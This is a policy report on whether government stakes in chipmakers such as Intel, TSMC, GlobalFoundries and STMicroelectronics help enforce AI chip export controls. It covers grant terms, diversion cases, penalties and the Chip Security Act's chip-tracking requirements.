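The government has real leverage over one corporate decision. It holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use this only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, and the right expires after five years. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) gives a closing share price of $57.40 in late November 2026. At that price, the government's discount would be worth about

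($57.40 − $20) × 240.5 million = $9.0 billion

Intel's other shareholders would bear most of that cost, so the company has a strong reason to keep its factories. But the warrant does not cover where Intel's chips go.

An ordinary investor can also pressure managers by threatening to sell. Commerce could not sell any shares for the first year, and it can now sell only through offerings spread among many buyers. It therefore cannot threaten to sell its whole stake to an investor who wants to replace the board.

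Congress could give Commerce more power. The agreement lets Commerce change the terms without Intel's consent to the extent that a new federal statute requires it. If Congress ordered federal shareholders to collect export records, for example, Commerce could amend the contract to require Intel to provide them. But that power would come from the statute, and Congress could impose the same requirement on Nvidia, in which the government owns no shares.

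### What Commerce gave up

The government already had a contract with Intel that gave it much more say over the company's conduct. Intel signed this grant agreement in November 2024, in return for up to $7.865 billion towards factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Several of its terms could have helped to enforce chip controls:

- Intel had to send Commerce regular reports and tell it within five business days when a director joined or left the board.
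- Commerce officials, auditors and outside consultants could visit the subsidized factories and other Intel sites, and examine any records relevant to the projects. Intel could withhold some trade secrets, such as its manufacturing recipes.
- Intel had to obey export control laws and maintain procedures for complying with them. Any violation counted as a breach of the grant agreement, apart from minor technical ones.
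- Each project needed a plan to prevent counterfeiting, with "requirements to integrate security features into production processes" and controls against the cloning or relabelling of chips after sale.

The agreement did not mention location verification, and the security features were meant to stop counterfeits. The plan would still have been a useful starting point, because it required Intel to address the relabelling that can fool inspectors.

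Commerce could also punish a breach quickly. It could stop payments, demand a plan to fix the problem or begin proceedings to exclude Intel from government contracts. It could ask a court to order Intel to file its reports, admit inspectors or comply with the law. Commerce could demand its money back if Intel made a materially false statement, but not for an export violation alone. Intel had to confirm that it was complying with export law each time it requested a payment, so if it had hidden a serious violation, it could have had to repay some or all of the grant.

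Commerce gave up nearly all of these terms five days after agreeing to take the shares. The amendment, reproduced in full in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, deletes the sections on reporting, counterfeit prevention and inspections, along with Intel's promises on export compliance and most of the penalties. Intel still had to obey export law, and BIS kept its own powers to investigate, but Commerce lost an extra layer of supervision that it could back by threatening to withhold money.

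Public criticism of the change focused on other losses. A letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that the original award had restricted share buybacks for five years, given the government part of any excess profits and tied payments to construction milestones.

The grant agreement also let the government claw back money it had already paid. If Intel missed the deadline for finishing a factory, Commerce could demand up to the full amount it had paid for that factory, or up to a fifth if Intel expected to finish within a year of the deadline. When Intel announced the share deal, it said the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received would end, "to create permanency of capital".

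The amendment kept one claw-back for unfinished factories but made it almost meaningless by changing the definition of "finished". Intel now only had to spend $7.865 billion on eligible costs across all the factories, rather than complete each one, and it could count nearly a year of earlier spending. Intel certified at the time of the amendment that it had already spent that much, so it met the condition from the start.

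Commerce kept the "guardrails" that the CHIPS Act requires. These restrict Intel from expanding chip production in countries such as China for ten years, and from sharing sensitive technology with certain foreign organizations. Intel may have to return grant money if it breaks these rules. They are the closest thing to an export control left in the agreement, but they cover factories and know-how, not who buys the finished chips.

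A government can become a shareholder in a company without losing its rights to inspect it. In August 2025, however, Commerce exchanged a contract with inspection rights and export obligations for shares with neither, which was a poor exchange for chip controls. Commerce could have taken the shares and kept the grant terms, but it chose not to.

### How Commerce got the shares

The court documents that emerged in November 2026 help explain why Intel agreed. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion of its grants by March 2025, when the new administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate, according to TechSpot. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, had called the grant contract "ironclad" three months earlier. By the summer, Intel had also asked for $850 million that it said it had earned but not received.

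Export controls then came into the dispute. On 5 August, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman to ask about chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's investments in Chinese chip companies. He also asked about Cadence, a design-software company that Tan used to run, which had pleaded guilty to illegally selling its products to a Chinese military university. Two days later President Trump called on Tan to resign, and on 11 August the two men met at the White House. Trump later said he asked for 10 percent of Intel at that meeting. None of the main terms that Intel published addressed Cotton's concerns, and the amendment to the grant agreement removed Intel's promise to keep export-compliance procedures.

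About a week after the meeting, David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, made Intel an offer. According to Intel's notes of a call with its finance chief, which Stan quotes from a report by *WIRED*, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He suggested that the company consider the value of having the administration on its side, including in its dealings with customers. The minutes show that the board did not find the financial terms attractive. It approved the deal two days later.

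In a motion to dismiss Paisner's lawsuit, Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The share agreement calls the deal "the product of negotiation between sophisticated parties", but this is standard legal wording and weak evidence of what happened. The removal of so many grant conditions is better evidence that Intel got something in return. CTech reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Tan had said before the White House meeting that he did not want the CHIPS Act money, but neither man explained why.

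Both accounts can be true, since a company can bargain over the terms of a deal it does not feel free to refuse. Either way, the government used power it had before it owned any Intel shares. It controlled billions of dollars Intel was expecting, it could help or harm Intel's business in other ways, and the president could publicly threaten the chief executive's job.

The deal also reduced that power, because Commerce could no longer threaten to withhold the $5.695 billion once it had paid it. About 143 million shares remained in escrow in mid-2026. At $20 a share, that means Commerce still had roughly $2.9 billion of Secure Enclave payments that it could hold back. If Commerce wanted Intel to test location verification today, those payments would probably give it more influence than its votes.

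The shares might still help informally, because a manager may be more open with an official from one of the company's largest shareholders. But this official also comes from the department that issues Intel's export licences, so it would be hard to tell which role had made the manager more open. When Intel warned investors about the deal, it mentioned both the government's votes and its power over the laws and regulations that affect the company.

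### The Paisner lawsuit

Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf and wants the court to cancel the government's entire stake. His main claim, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026), is that Tan and the board breached their duties to Intel. He argues that the directors acted under threat and gave away shares in return for money the government already owed the company. He also argues that the contract is void because no law allows the Commerce Department to own shares in a public company.

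The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce, replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* is closer to Paisner's position, arguing that earlier governments used such laws for grants, loans and subsidies, and that using them to become a shareholder may be illegal. Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorized.

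Paisner filed the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026. Commerce moved it to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

If Paisner won, the government would lose its shares, and Commerce might not get the old grant conditions back. Relying on ownership for enforcement carries this risk when the legal basis for the ownership is in doubt. BIS's powers do not depend on the outcome of the case.

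### Later American stakes

Commerce has since used the same approach with smaller companies. In December 2025 it signed a preliminary letter of intent to invest up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money in the start-up xLight, and the department would receive shares in return. xLight is developing a powerful laser for the machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Tan's predecessor as head of Intel. Commerce announced seven more companies in July 2026.

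Even a large stake in xLight would do little for location verification, because the company makes equipment for chip factories and has no AI chips to track. The stake might help the government keep a valuable technology out of China, but that is a separate export control problem. A letter of intent comes before the final contract, so Commerce can ask for inspection rights or export-compliance terms while the company still needs its money. The Council on Foreign Relations complains that the administration has disclosed few details of how its equity deals work, so outsiders may find it hard to learn whether Commerce does this.

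### Japan's golden share in Rapidus

Japan has kept more formal power over Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, were its first shareholders, but most of its early money came from the state as research funding. A 2025 legal change allowed the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, to invest directly. The agency invested ¥100 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, and the government planned to invest more.

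The state has fewer votes in Rapidus than an investment of this size would normally bring, because much of its money went into shares that have no vote at first. This leaves daily management to the company. The state can convert these shares into voting shares if Rapidus gets into serious trouble. It also has a golden share, which lets it veto major management decisions.

This arrangement and the American warrant both protect an investment in domestic factories. Intel can sell its foundry if it is willing to let the government buy cheap shares, whereas a veto can stop a sale whatever the buyer offers. The veto is therefore a better defence against a foreign takeover that would carry technology abroad, an obvious danger for a company that Japan has paid so much to create.

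Neither tool would help much with the diversion of finished chips. A government that can veto a merger does not thereby learn who ordered a batch of processors or whether the buyer's address is real. There is also no record yet of how the state would behave, because Rapidus does not aim to begin mass production until 2027.

The convertible shares are the more interesting idea for chip controls. A government could hold a passive stake that gained votes if the company committed a serious export violation. The government would stay out of management in normal times but could replace the directors if they ignored chip diversion. Japan designed its version for business trouble, and the Intel agreement has no similar provision.

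### Powers compared

The table compares the three kinds of stake with Intel's original grant agreement, under which the government owned no shares. "Block a sale" means stopping a sale of chips to a suspicious buyer. The entries for a controlling stake assume that the holder can choose most of the board, as Abu Dhabi can at GlobalFoundries.

| Can the government... | Passive stake, as in Intel | Golden share | Controlling stake | Intel's 2024 grant agreement |
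|---|---|---|---|---|
| See shipment records? | No; at most some board papers | Only if the terms say so | Through the directors, who may have to keep them confidential | Partly; it could inspect records related to the subsidized factories |
| Appoint directors? | No; it must vote for the board's candidates | Not usually | Yes | No, but Intel had to report changes |
| Block a sale? | No | Only if the terms cover such sales | Yes, through the board and managers | No, but it could stop payments after an export violation |
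| Order a security feature? | No | No; it can only refuse decisions | Yes, through the board, for chips the company designs | Partly; Intel had to build in features against counterfeiting |

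## What state owners did when chips were diverted

Three chipmakers provide some evidence of what governments have done about diversion, as opposed to what their legal rights as shareholders would let them do. TSMC, GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics all had long-standing state shareholders when their products reached users that export controls or sanctions should have stopped from getting them. Only the TSMC case involves AI chips. GlobalFoundries shipped less advanced chips without a licence, and the STMicroelectronics parts that Ukraine has recovered from Russian weapons are mostly cheap, general-purpose controllers.

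### TSMC and the chips in Huawei's processors

Taiwan owns its TSMC shares through the National Development Fund, which belongs to the cabinet. In December 2025 the fund held 1.65 billion shares, or 6.38 percent of the company, according to TSMC's annual report. The next largest government holding was Singapore's, at 2.08 percent.

The fund also has one of the ten seats on TSMC's board, whereas the United States has none on Intel's. The fund has no special right to its seat. Taiwanese law lets any shareholder with at least 1 percent of the shares nominate a candidate, and the shareholders then vote. The board held four regular meetings in 2025. Its Audit and Risk Committee looks more closely at legal compliance and whistleblower reports, and TSMC's top lawyer briefs the committee every quarter. The state's director is not a member because, as TSMC explains, the law allows only independent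 directors on that committee. The committee's chair reports to the full board, so the state's director might hear of a serious export problem later than the committee does.

The diversion came to light in 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC. The United States restricts sales to Huawei, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had apparently ordered the chip. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the US government put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

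Estimates of how many chips were involved are rough. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, also relying on Reuters, puts the number at nearly 3 million. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Huawei had used a shell company to order "potentially millions". We cannot tell from these figures alone how many processors Huawei could build, because its later 910C uses two such chips. TSMC knows exactly how many chips it made for Sophgo but has not published the number.

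TSMC says it could not easily have known where the chips would go because its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of the final user (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it, but argues that this order should have raised suspicion. The chip had tens of billions of transistors and would have been very expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. The criticism is fair but easier to make in hindsight, because foundries regularly serve small companies with ambitious designs.

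No public record shows the National Development Fund asking about Sophgo, before or after the discovery. A director who attends four board meetings a year would be unlikely to notice a customer like Sophgo on their own, because TSMC has hundreds of customers and the ten largest supplied 76 percent of its revenue in 2024.

Taiwan had more contact with the problem as a regulator than as a shareholder. Its International Trade Administration had certified TSMC's internal export compliance programme, which requires customers to state what their chips are for, though they can lie. According to TSMC's 2024 annual report, the company told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted organization might have obtained a customer's chip. Taiwan therefore received this notice in the same month as the United States, which owned no TSMC shares. The fund's director may have heard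 earlier in private, but there is no evidence of it.

The holding gave Taiwan little financial reason to be lenient. If the United States fined TSMC $1 billion, the fund's share of the loss would be about $64 million, while its dividend for the last quarter of 2024 alone was about NT$7.4 billion, or $230 million. The orders were also not very important to TSMC. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so a maximum fine of $1 billion would imply sales of $500 million, less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. Taiwan had much more to lose if its largest company lost the trust of the United States, and this may have encouraged it to favour stricter checks.

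The American investigation appears to be unfinished. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could be fined more than $1 billion. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, described TSMC as still under investigation in March 2026. No settlement appears to have become public since then. TSMC's latest annual report lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding, but an investigation can last years before anyone brings a case.

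BIS has introduced a rule requiring foundries to check such orders more carefully. TSMC also seems to have become more cautious. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC stopped working with PowerAIR, a company in Singapore, in early 2025 after an internal investigation.

### Taiwan's later export rules

Taiwan has tightened its own controls since the discovery, using laws and regulations rather than its TSMC shares. In April 2025 it amended an industrial law to require companies in sensitive industries to get approval before they invest in certain countries or deploy key technologies abroad. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the amendment also introduced penalties for unauthorized exports of sensitive technology. In June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list.

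In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip shipments to South Africa, in a dispute over South Africa's efforts to weaken ties with it. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Weaponizes Chip Sector to Deter China on World Stage* (2025) calls these the first chip controls Taiwan had unilaterally imposed on a country. Although the dispute was not about smuggling, the measure showed that the government could restrict every chip company's exports at once, whether or not it owned shares in them.

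According to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*, exporting AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan in June 2026. Prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers with other offences, such as forging documents, and the first known detentions came only in May. Officials were discussing stricter rules as part of trade talks with the United States. The TSMC holding could not make up for the missing law, since the fund's director can question TSMC's managers but has no power over a reseller who buys finished servers and ships them to China.

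### GlobalFoundries and the missed name

Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's investment fund, had far more power over GlobalFoundries than Taiwan had over TSMC. It owned the whole company until GlobalFoundries went public in October 2021, and it kept more than 80 percent for several years afterward, so it could choose most of the directors. Even so, GlobalFoundries made 74 illegal shipments between February 2021 and October 2022, 25 of them while Mubadala was the sole owner.

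The wafers went to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company that tests and packages chips. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) describes how a clerical error let them through:

1. In February 2020 a Chinese customer asked GlobalFoundries to send its finished wafers to SJ Semiconductor for packaging. This was legal at the time.
2. Someone entered the customer's name in the "ship to" field of the order system, where SJ Semiconductor's name should have gone. SJ Semiconductor appeared only in the address field.
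3. In December 2020 the United States added SJ Semiconductor to its Entity List, which names organizations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. The reason was its links with the Chinese foundry SMIC.
4. GlobalFoundries' software compared the "sold to" and "ship to" names with the list but did not check the address, so the shipments continued.

The form for a second customer that used SJ Semiconductor was correct, so the software blocked those shipments. GlobalFoundries applied for a licence, which took effect in August 2021. For the next 14 months, the company sent the second customer's wafers to SJ Semiconductor under that licence while illegally sending the first customer's wafers there.

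The illegal shipments contained about 5,697 wafers worth $17.1 million. The wafers fell into lightly controlled categories and were not advanced AI chips. GlobalFoundries found the error itself and reported it to BIS in April 2023, about 26 months after the first illegal shipment, then submitted a further report that November.

A controlling owner could have ordered an audit of the screening software, and comparing addresses with the Entity List would have caught this error. There is no public sign that Mubadala ordered one. Investment funds seldom examine how a company fills in its order forms, so a controlling stake probably offers little protection against such mistakes unless the owner employs people to look for them.

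### A foreign owner in a defence business

The American government had reasons to limit Mubadala's involvement. GlobalFoundries makes chips for the US military, including at a Vermont factory it took over from IBM in 2015. American security rules normally bar a foreign-controlled company from classified work unless it keeps the foreign owner away from that work.

One common solution is a special security agreement. The foreign owner can have a representative on the American business's board, but American citizens with security clearances must also sit on the board and oversee classified matters. A proxy agreement is stricter. The owner gives most of its voting rights to cleared American citizens and keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

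Arrangements like these allow a foundry owned by Abu Dhabi to produce sensitive American chips. They also limit how much the owner can help with export enforcement, because a fund can't supervise all of a business's shipments if it isn't allowed to examine part of the business. Abu Dhabi also had no regulatory role in the case, because the wafers left from the United States and were subject to American rules.

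### Was the penalty lenient?

BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 in November 2024 for 74 illegal shipments. The legal maximum for each shipment was $364,992 or twice its value, whichever was greater. That comes to about $48.5 million for all 74, so the fine was roughly 1 percent of what BIS could have imposed.

Fines on companies without a state owner were much larger relative to the value of the goods. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for sending hard drives to Huawei. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, $252 million over 56 shipments to SMIC. This was the legal maximum, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

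| Company | State shareholder | Value of goods | Fine | Fine compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Abu Dhabi | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Seagate | None | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | Up to 27% |
| Applied Materials | None | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

The contrast is weak evidence that Abu Dhabi's ownership protected GlobalFoundries. BIS (2024) attributed the reduction to the company's voluntary disclosure, cooperation and repairs to its procedures. The violation also came from a clerical error, and BIS had licensed another customer's shipments to the same recipient. Chip-factory equipment is more sensitive because SMIC could use it to make chips for years. BIS has also imposed much higher fines under the Trump administration, which took office after the GlobalFoundries settlement.

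The German company Bosch also cooperated, but it has no state owner. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that Bosch sent sensors and software to Huawei for four years. It paid 72 times as much as GlobalFoundries but avoided criminal prosecution, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Bosch therefore earned leniency by cooperating, without having a state owner, though its case differs too much from GlobalFoundries' to show what fine would have been fair.

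GlobalFoundries was a military supplier, and less than three weeks after the fine, the Commerce Department finalized an award of up to $1.5 billion for its factories. These ties may have given the American government reasons to be lenient, but there is no evidence that they affected the fine. The award shows that a department can have a financial relationship with a company it regulates even if it owns no shares in it.

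### Washington becomes a second state shareholder

In July 2026 the Commerce Department also agreed to take a stake in GlobalFoundries. It signed a letter of intent to give the company $300 million for research on silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries to receive $300M in federal funding for silicon photonics research* (2026) puts the government's stake at 1 percent. NIST (2026), the Commerce agency that announced the funding, said the government's stakes in this group of companies would be minority and non-controlling.

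Commerce had already committed $375 million to the company's quantum-chip business in May. BriefGlance's *GlobalFoundries Launches Quantum Manufacturing Unit with $375M U.S. Government Backing* says this award also came with a stake of about 1 percent in the company. If the stakes are separate and both deals close, Commerce would own about 2 percent.

A fine would have a tiny effect on the government's finances. If BIS again fined the company $500,000, a 2 percent shareholder would bear $10,000 of the loss. Even the maximum fine of $48.5 million would cost that shareholder less than $1 million. Commerce has a much stronger interest in the success of the projects it is funding, which a heavy fine or an export ban could delay. It would have that interest even if the funding were an ordinary grant.

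### STMicroelectronics and Russian weapons

The STMicroelectronics case involves ordinary controllers and other components, not AI chips, and none of the proposed location checks would apply to them. It is still relevant because the two state shareholders have used their influence openly, so observers can see what they cared about.

France and Italy hold their shares in STMicroelectronics through a joint company that they own equally. Each had an indirect stake of about 13.9 percent at the end of 2023, according to the chipmaker's *Principal Shareholders*. Bpifrance, a French state investment bank, holds France's half of the joint company, and Italy's economy ministry holds the other half. The two countries propose members of the supervisory board, which oversees STMicroelectronics' managers, but they cannot always get the outcome they want.

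In April 2025 STMicro's board rejected Italy's nominee, Marcello Sala, a senior treasury official. *STMicro independent board members block appointment of Italy's Sala* (Loève and Vifflin, 2025) quotes Nicolas Dufourcq, a board member who also runs Bpifrance, as saying that the independent members together had a veto. Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, then promised "criticism and opposition" towards the chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery (Reuters, *Italy says it opposes the CEO of STMicro*, 2025). According to Reuters, Italy wanted France to help replace Chery, but France supported him, and the company turned down a second attempt to appoint Italy's candidate.

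The dispute eased after STMicroelectronics promised in September not to cut jobs in Italy. The Star's *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome* (2025) reports that the company then accepted two other Italian candidates, including the former ambassador Armando Varricchio. In May 2026 the board chose Varricchio as its chairman and Dufourcq as vice-chairman, so its two most senior members are now people the two states put forward.

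Throughout this period, Ukraine kept finding the company's chips in Russian weapons, as campaigners and journalists have reported since at least January 2023. By May 2026, a Ukrainian military database contained 270 entries for STMicroelectronics parts in drones, cruise missiles and electronic-warfare equipment, more than twice as many as for any other European manufacturer. *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones* (Tang, 2026) reports that more than half of these entries were for the STM32, a family of small controllers that help steer drones. Each entry records a part, so the database does not show how many chips Russia has obtained.

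Tang traced a possible route for STMicroelectronics chips to Russia. A Hong Kong subsidiary of the American distributor Avnet sold STMicroelectronics controllers to a Chinese maker of drone motor controls. That maker supplied another Chinese firm, whose subsidiary exported drone equipment to Russia. Tang could not show that any chip in a recovered weapon had followed this route, and found no evidence that STMicroelectronics had broken export rules or sanctions. STMicroelectronics told Tang that it complied with sanctions and did not condone misuse of its products.

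The one visible warning sign was that the Chinese manufacturer's purchases from the Avnet subsidiary rose from about $400,000 in 2024 to $1.95 million in 2025, an increase the manufacturer attributed to STMicroelectronics controllers. That sum is far too small to attract a supervisory board's attention. To notice such a change, a state shareholder would have to ask STMicroelectronics for reports on unusual growth in purchases by its distributors' customers, and neither France nor Italy is publicly known to have done so.

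The two countries could also act as regulators. The European Union, of which both are members, imposed restrictions on two of the Chinese companies that Tang investigated. In 2023 French magistrates brought preliminary charges against four people linked to Ommic, a chipmaker near Paris, over suspected chip smuggling to China and Russia, according to AP's *France suspects advanced chip technology is being smuggled into China and Russia* (2023). Investigators suspected an Ommic manager of delivering chips to Russian clients in person. Nobody has produced similar evidence against STMicroelectronics, so the Ommic case does not show that France spared STMicroelectronics because it owned shares in the company.

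Companies without state owners have the same problem. Khomenko and Frolova's *German-Made Chips Power Russian Shahed Drones, Investigation Finds* describes parts from the German chipmaker Infineon in several versions of the same Russian drone. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Western-made components found in weapons used in Russia's suspected Ukraine war crimes* covers an investigation that also identified parts from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. STMicroelectronics' high total may just reflect the popularity of its controllers, which are standard in drones and are produced by the hundred million every year. A fair comparison would divide the number of each company's chips found in weapons by the number of similar chips it sold.

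France and Italy evidently could put pressure on the company, because Italy did so for months. The known disputes were about appointments, the chief executive and Italian jobs. This is a discouraging precedent for a government that expects ownership to help with chip controls, because diversion competes for the government's attention with issues that affect voters at home.

### Nvidia, which had no state owner

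The Megaspeed investigation shows how a government can act without owning shares in the chip company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia's AI chips, and American investigators suspected it might be diverting them. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024.

In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

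The two departments published this account to answer press coverage they considered inaccurate, so it is likely to present their work favourably. It also omits how many chips had already been diverted. But if the dates are right, the regulator noticed the problem before it asked Nvidia for records, and it could obtain those records and enter the buyer's premises without being a shareholder. A seat on Nvidia's board would not have given the regulator the right to inspect a company in Singapore.

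### Did ownership bring an earlier warning?

None of the four state owners is known to have discovered the diversion at its company. An outside laboratory exposed the diversion of TSMC chips, GlobalFoundries found its own clerical error, and Ukrainian investigators recovered the STMicroelectronics parts. According to the American government, the clearest case of a regulator noticing suspicious activity first was Megaspeed, where the government had no stake in the chip's manufacturer or designer.

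Four cases cannot show that state ownership is useless, partly because successful prevention attracts little attention. If a state's director had persuaded TSMC to refuse a suspicious order in 2023, there would have been no diversion to investigate. The public learned that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, but not whether the compliance staff, the board or no one in particular had pressed for the decision.

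Silence about an owner's conduct after a diversion is also weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a state owner intervened privately, and let *r* be the probability that an intervention would become public. If none is reported, the chance that one took place is

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

If only one intervention in ten becomes public, finding no report of one lowers the chance that the state owner intervened from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If eight in ten become public, the chance falls to 17 percent. This share, *r*, probably differs between companies. Italy aired its complaints about STMicroelectronics at a press conference, while Taiwan's fund rarely argues with TSMC in public. Silence about Russian weapons is therefore slightly stronger evidence that Italy didn't intervene than silence about Sophgo is that Taiwan's fund didn't.

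The same reasoning applies to favouritism. An owner that asked a regulator to drop a case would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of such reports does not show that the owners behaved well. The small fine in the GlobalFoundries case at least has a published explanation. TSMC has not yet been penalised, so its treatment cannot be compared with other companies' penalties.

Taiwan's legislature or auditors could get better evidence by using documents to establish when the fund's director first heard about Sophgo, what the director asked TSMC's managers, and whether the director passed anything on to the export authorities before TSMC notified them in October 2024.

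## What governments can require without owning shares

A government can tell a chip company what to do without owning shares in it. It can pass a law, attach conditions to an export licence, demand records or, in an emergency, block the company's decisions. A stake helps to enforce chip controls only if it adds something to these powers. The United States has gone furthest in using such powers on AI chips, and in early December 2026 Congress was negotiating over whether to extend them. The Netherlands used emergency powers in 2025 against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in which it had no shares.

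### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that AI chips sent abroad can be checked for diversion. The most detailed version, dated 28 June 2026, is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the original bill in the House, offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill.

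The June text covers chips and computers that fall under the export-control entries for advanced AI hardware, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip still in the United States. A smuggler who bought servers from an American reseller would therefore start with chips that nobody had to track, although exporting them without a check would break the law.

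Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism". The term sounds like a piece of hardware, but the text accepts several quite different things:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
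- ping-based checks, the timed replies to a landmark server described earlier;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The "attestations" in the June text are declarations by a company and need no cryptographic signature from the chip. Commerce would choose among the methods and could vary them by region and by company. For example, it might accept a declaration from a large American cloud provider about its own data centres but require timed replies from a reseller in Malaysia.

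The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware. It also exempts foundries unless they design the chips they make, so TSMC would not have to install anything, but Intel would be responsible for the AI chips it designs.

The US Commerce Department could keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require foundries and anyone else involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips to supply the data for it. That data would include TSMC's production records, which Taiwan's seat on TSMC's board does not entitle the United States to see. Breaking the rules would carry the same penalties as any other export violation.

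### How the reporting duty changed

The original U.S. House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that avoided looking for such information would have had little to report.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, according to the wording quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A chip's failure to reply would then be reportable, which is necessary for timed replies to work. The committee's version ordered a final rule that "includes" this duty, but Huizenga's June text says the rule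 "may include" it.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 redraft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the checks must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
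| Report to BIS | Required, on credible information | Required, on credible information | Required, when a check fails | Optional for Commerce, when a check fails |
| Stronger checks later | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The July column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which shows old and new wording side by side. This redraft introduced audits, declarations and pings as options. It also told Commerce to study "workload verification methods", or ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing. That clause was the bill's only step towards reporting what customers use chips for. The August version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted for the previous year's defence bill, omits it.

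The August draft still had a drafter's question in the section on the register: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 text specifies the chip's location and user, and leaves the rest of the record's contents to Commerce.

### From the 2025 bills to the defence bill

Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, and senators introduced a companion. The House bill moved slowly until March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro over the alleged smuggling described earlier. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

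Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators planned to include it along with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy objected that such measures would damage global supply chains. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. Negotiators then had to agree on a common text.

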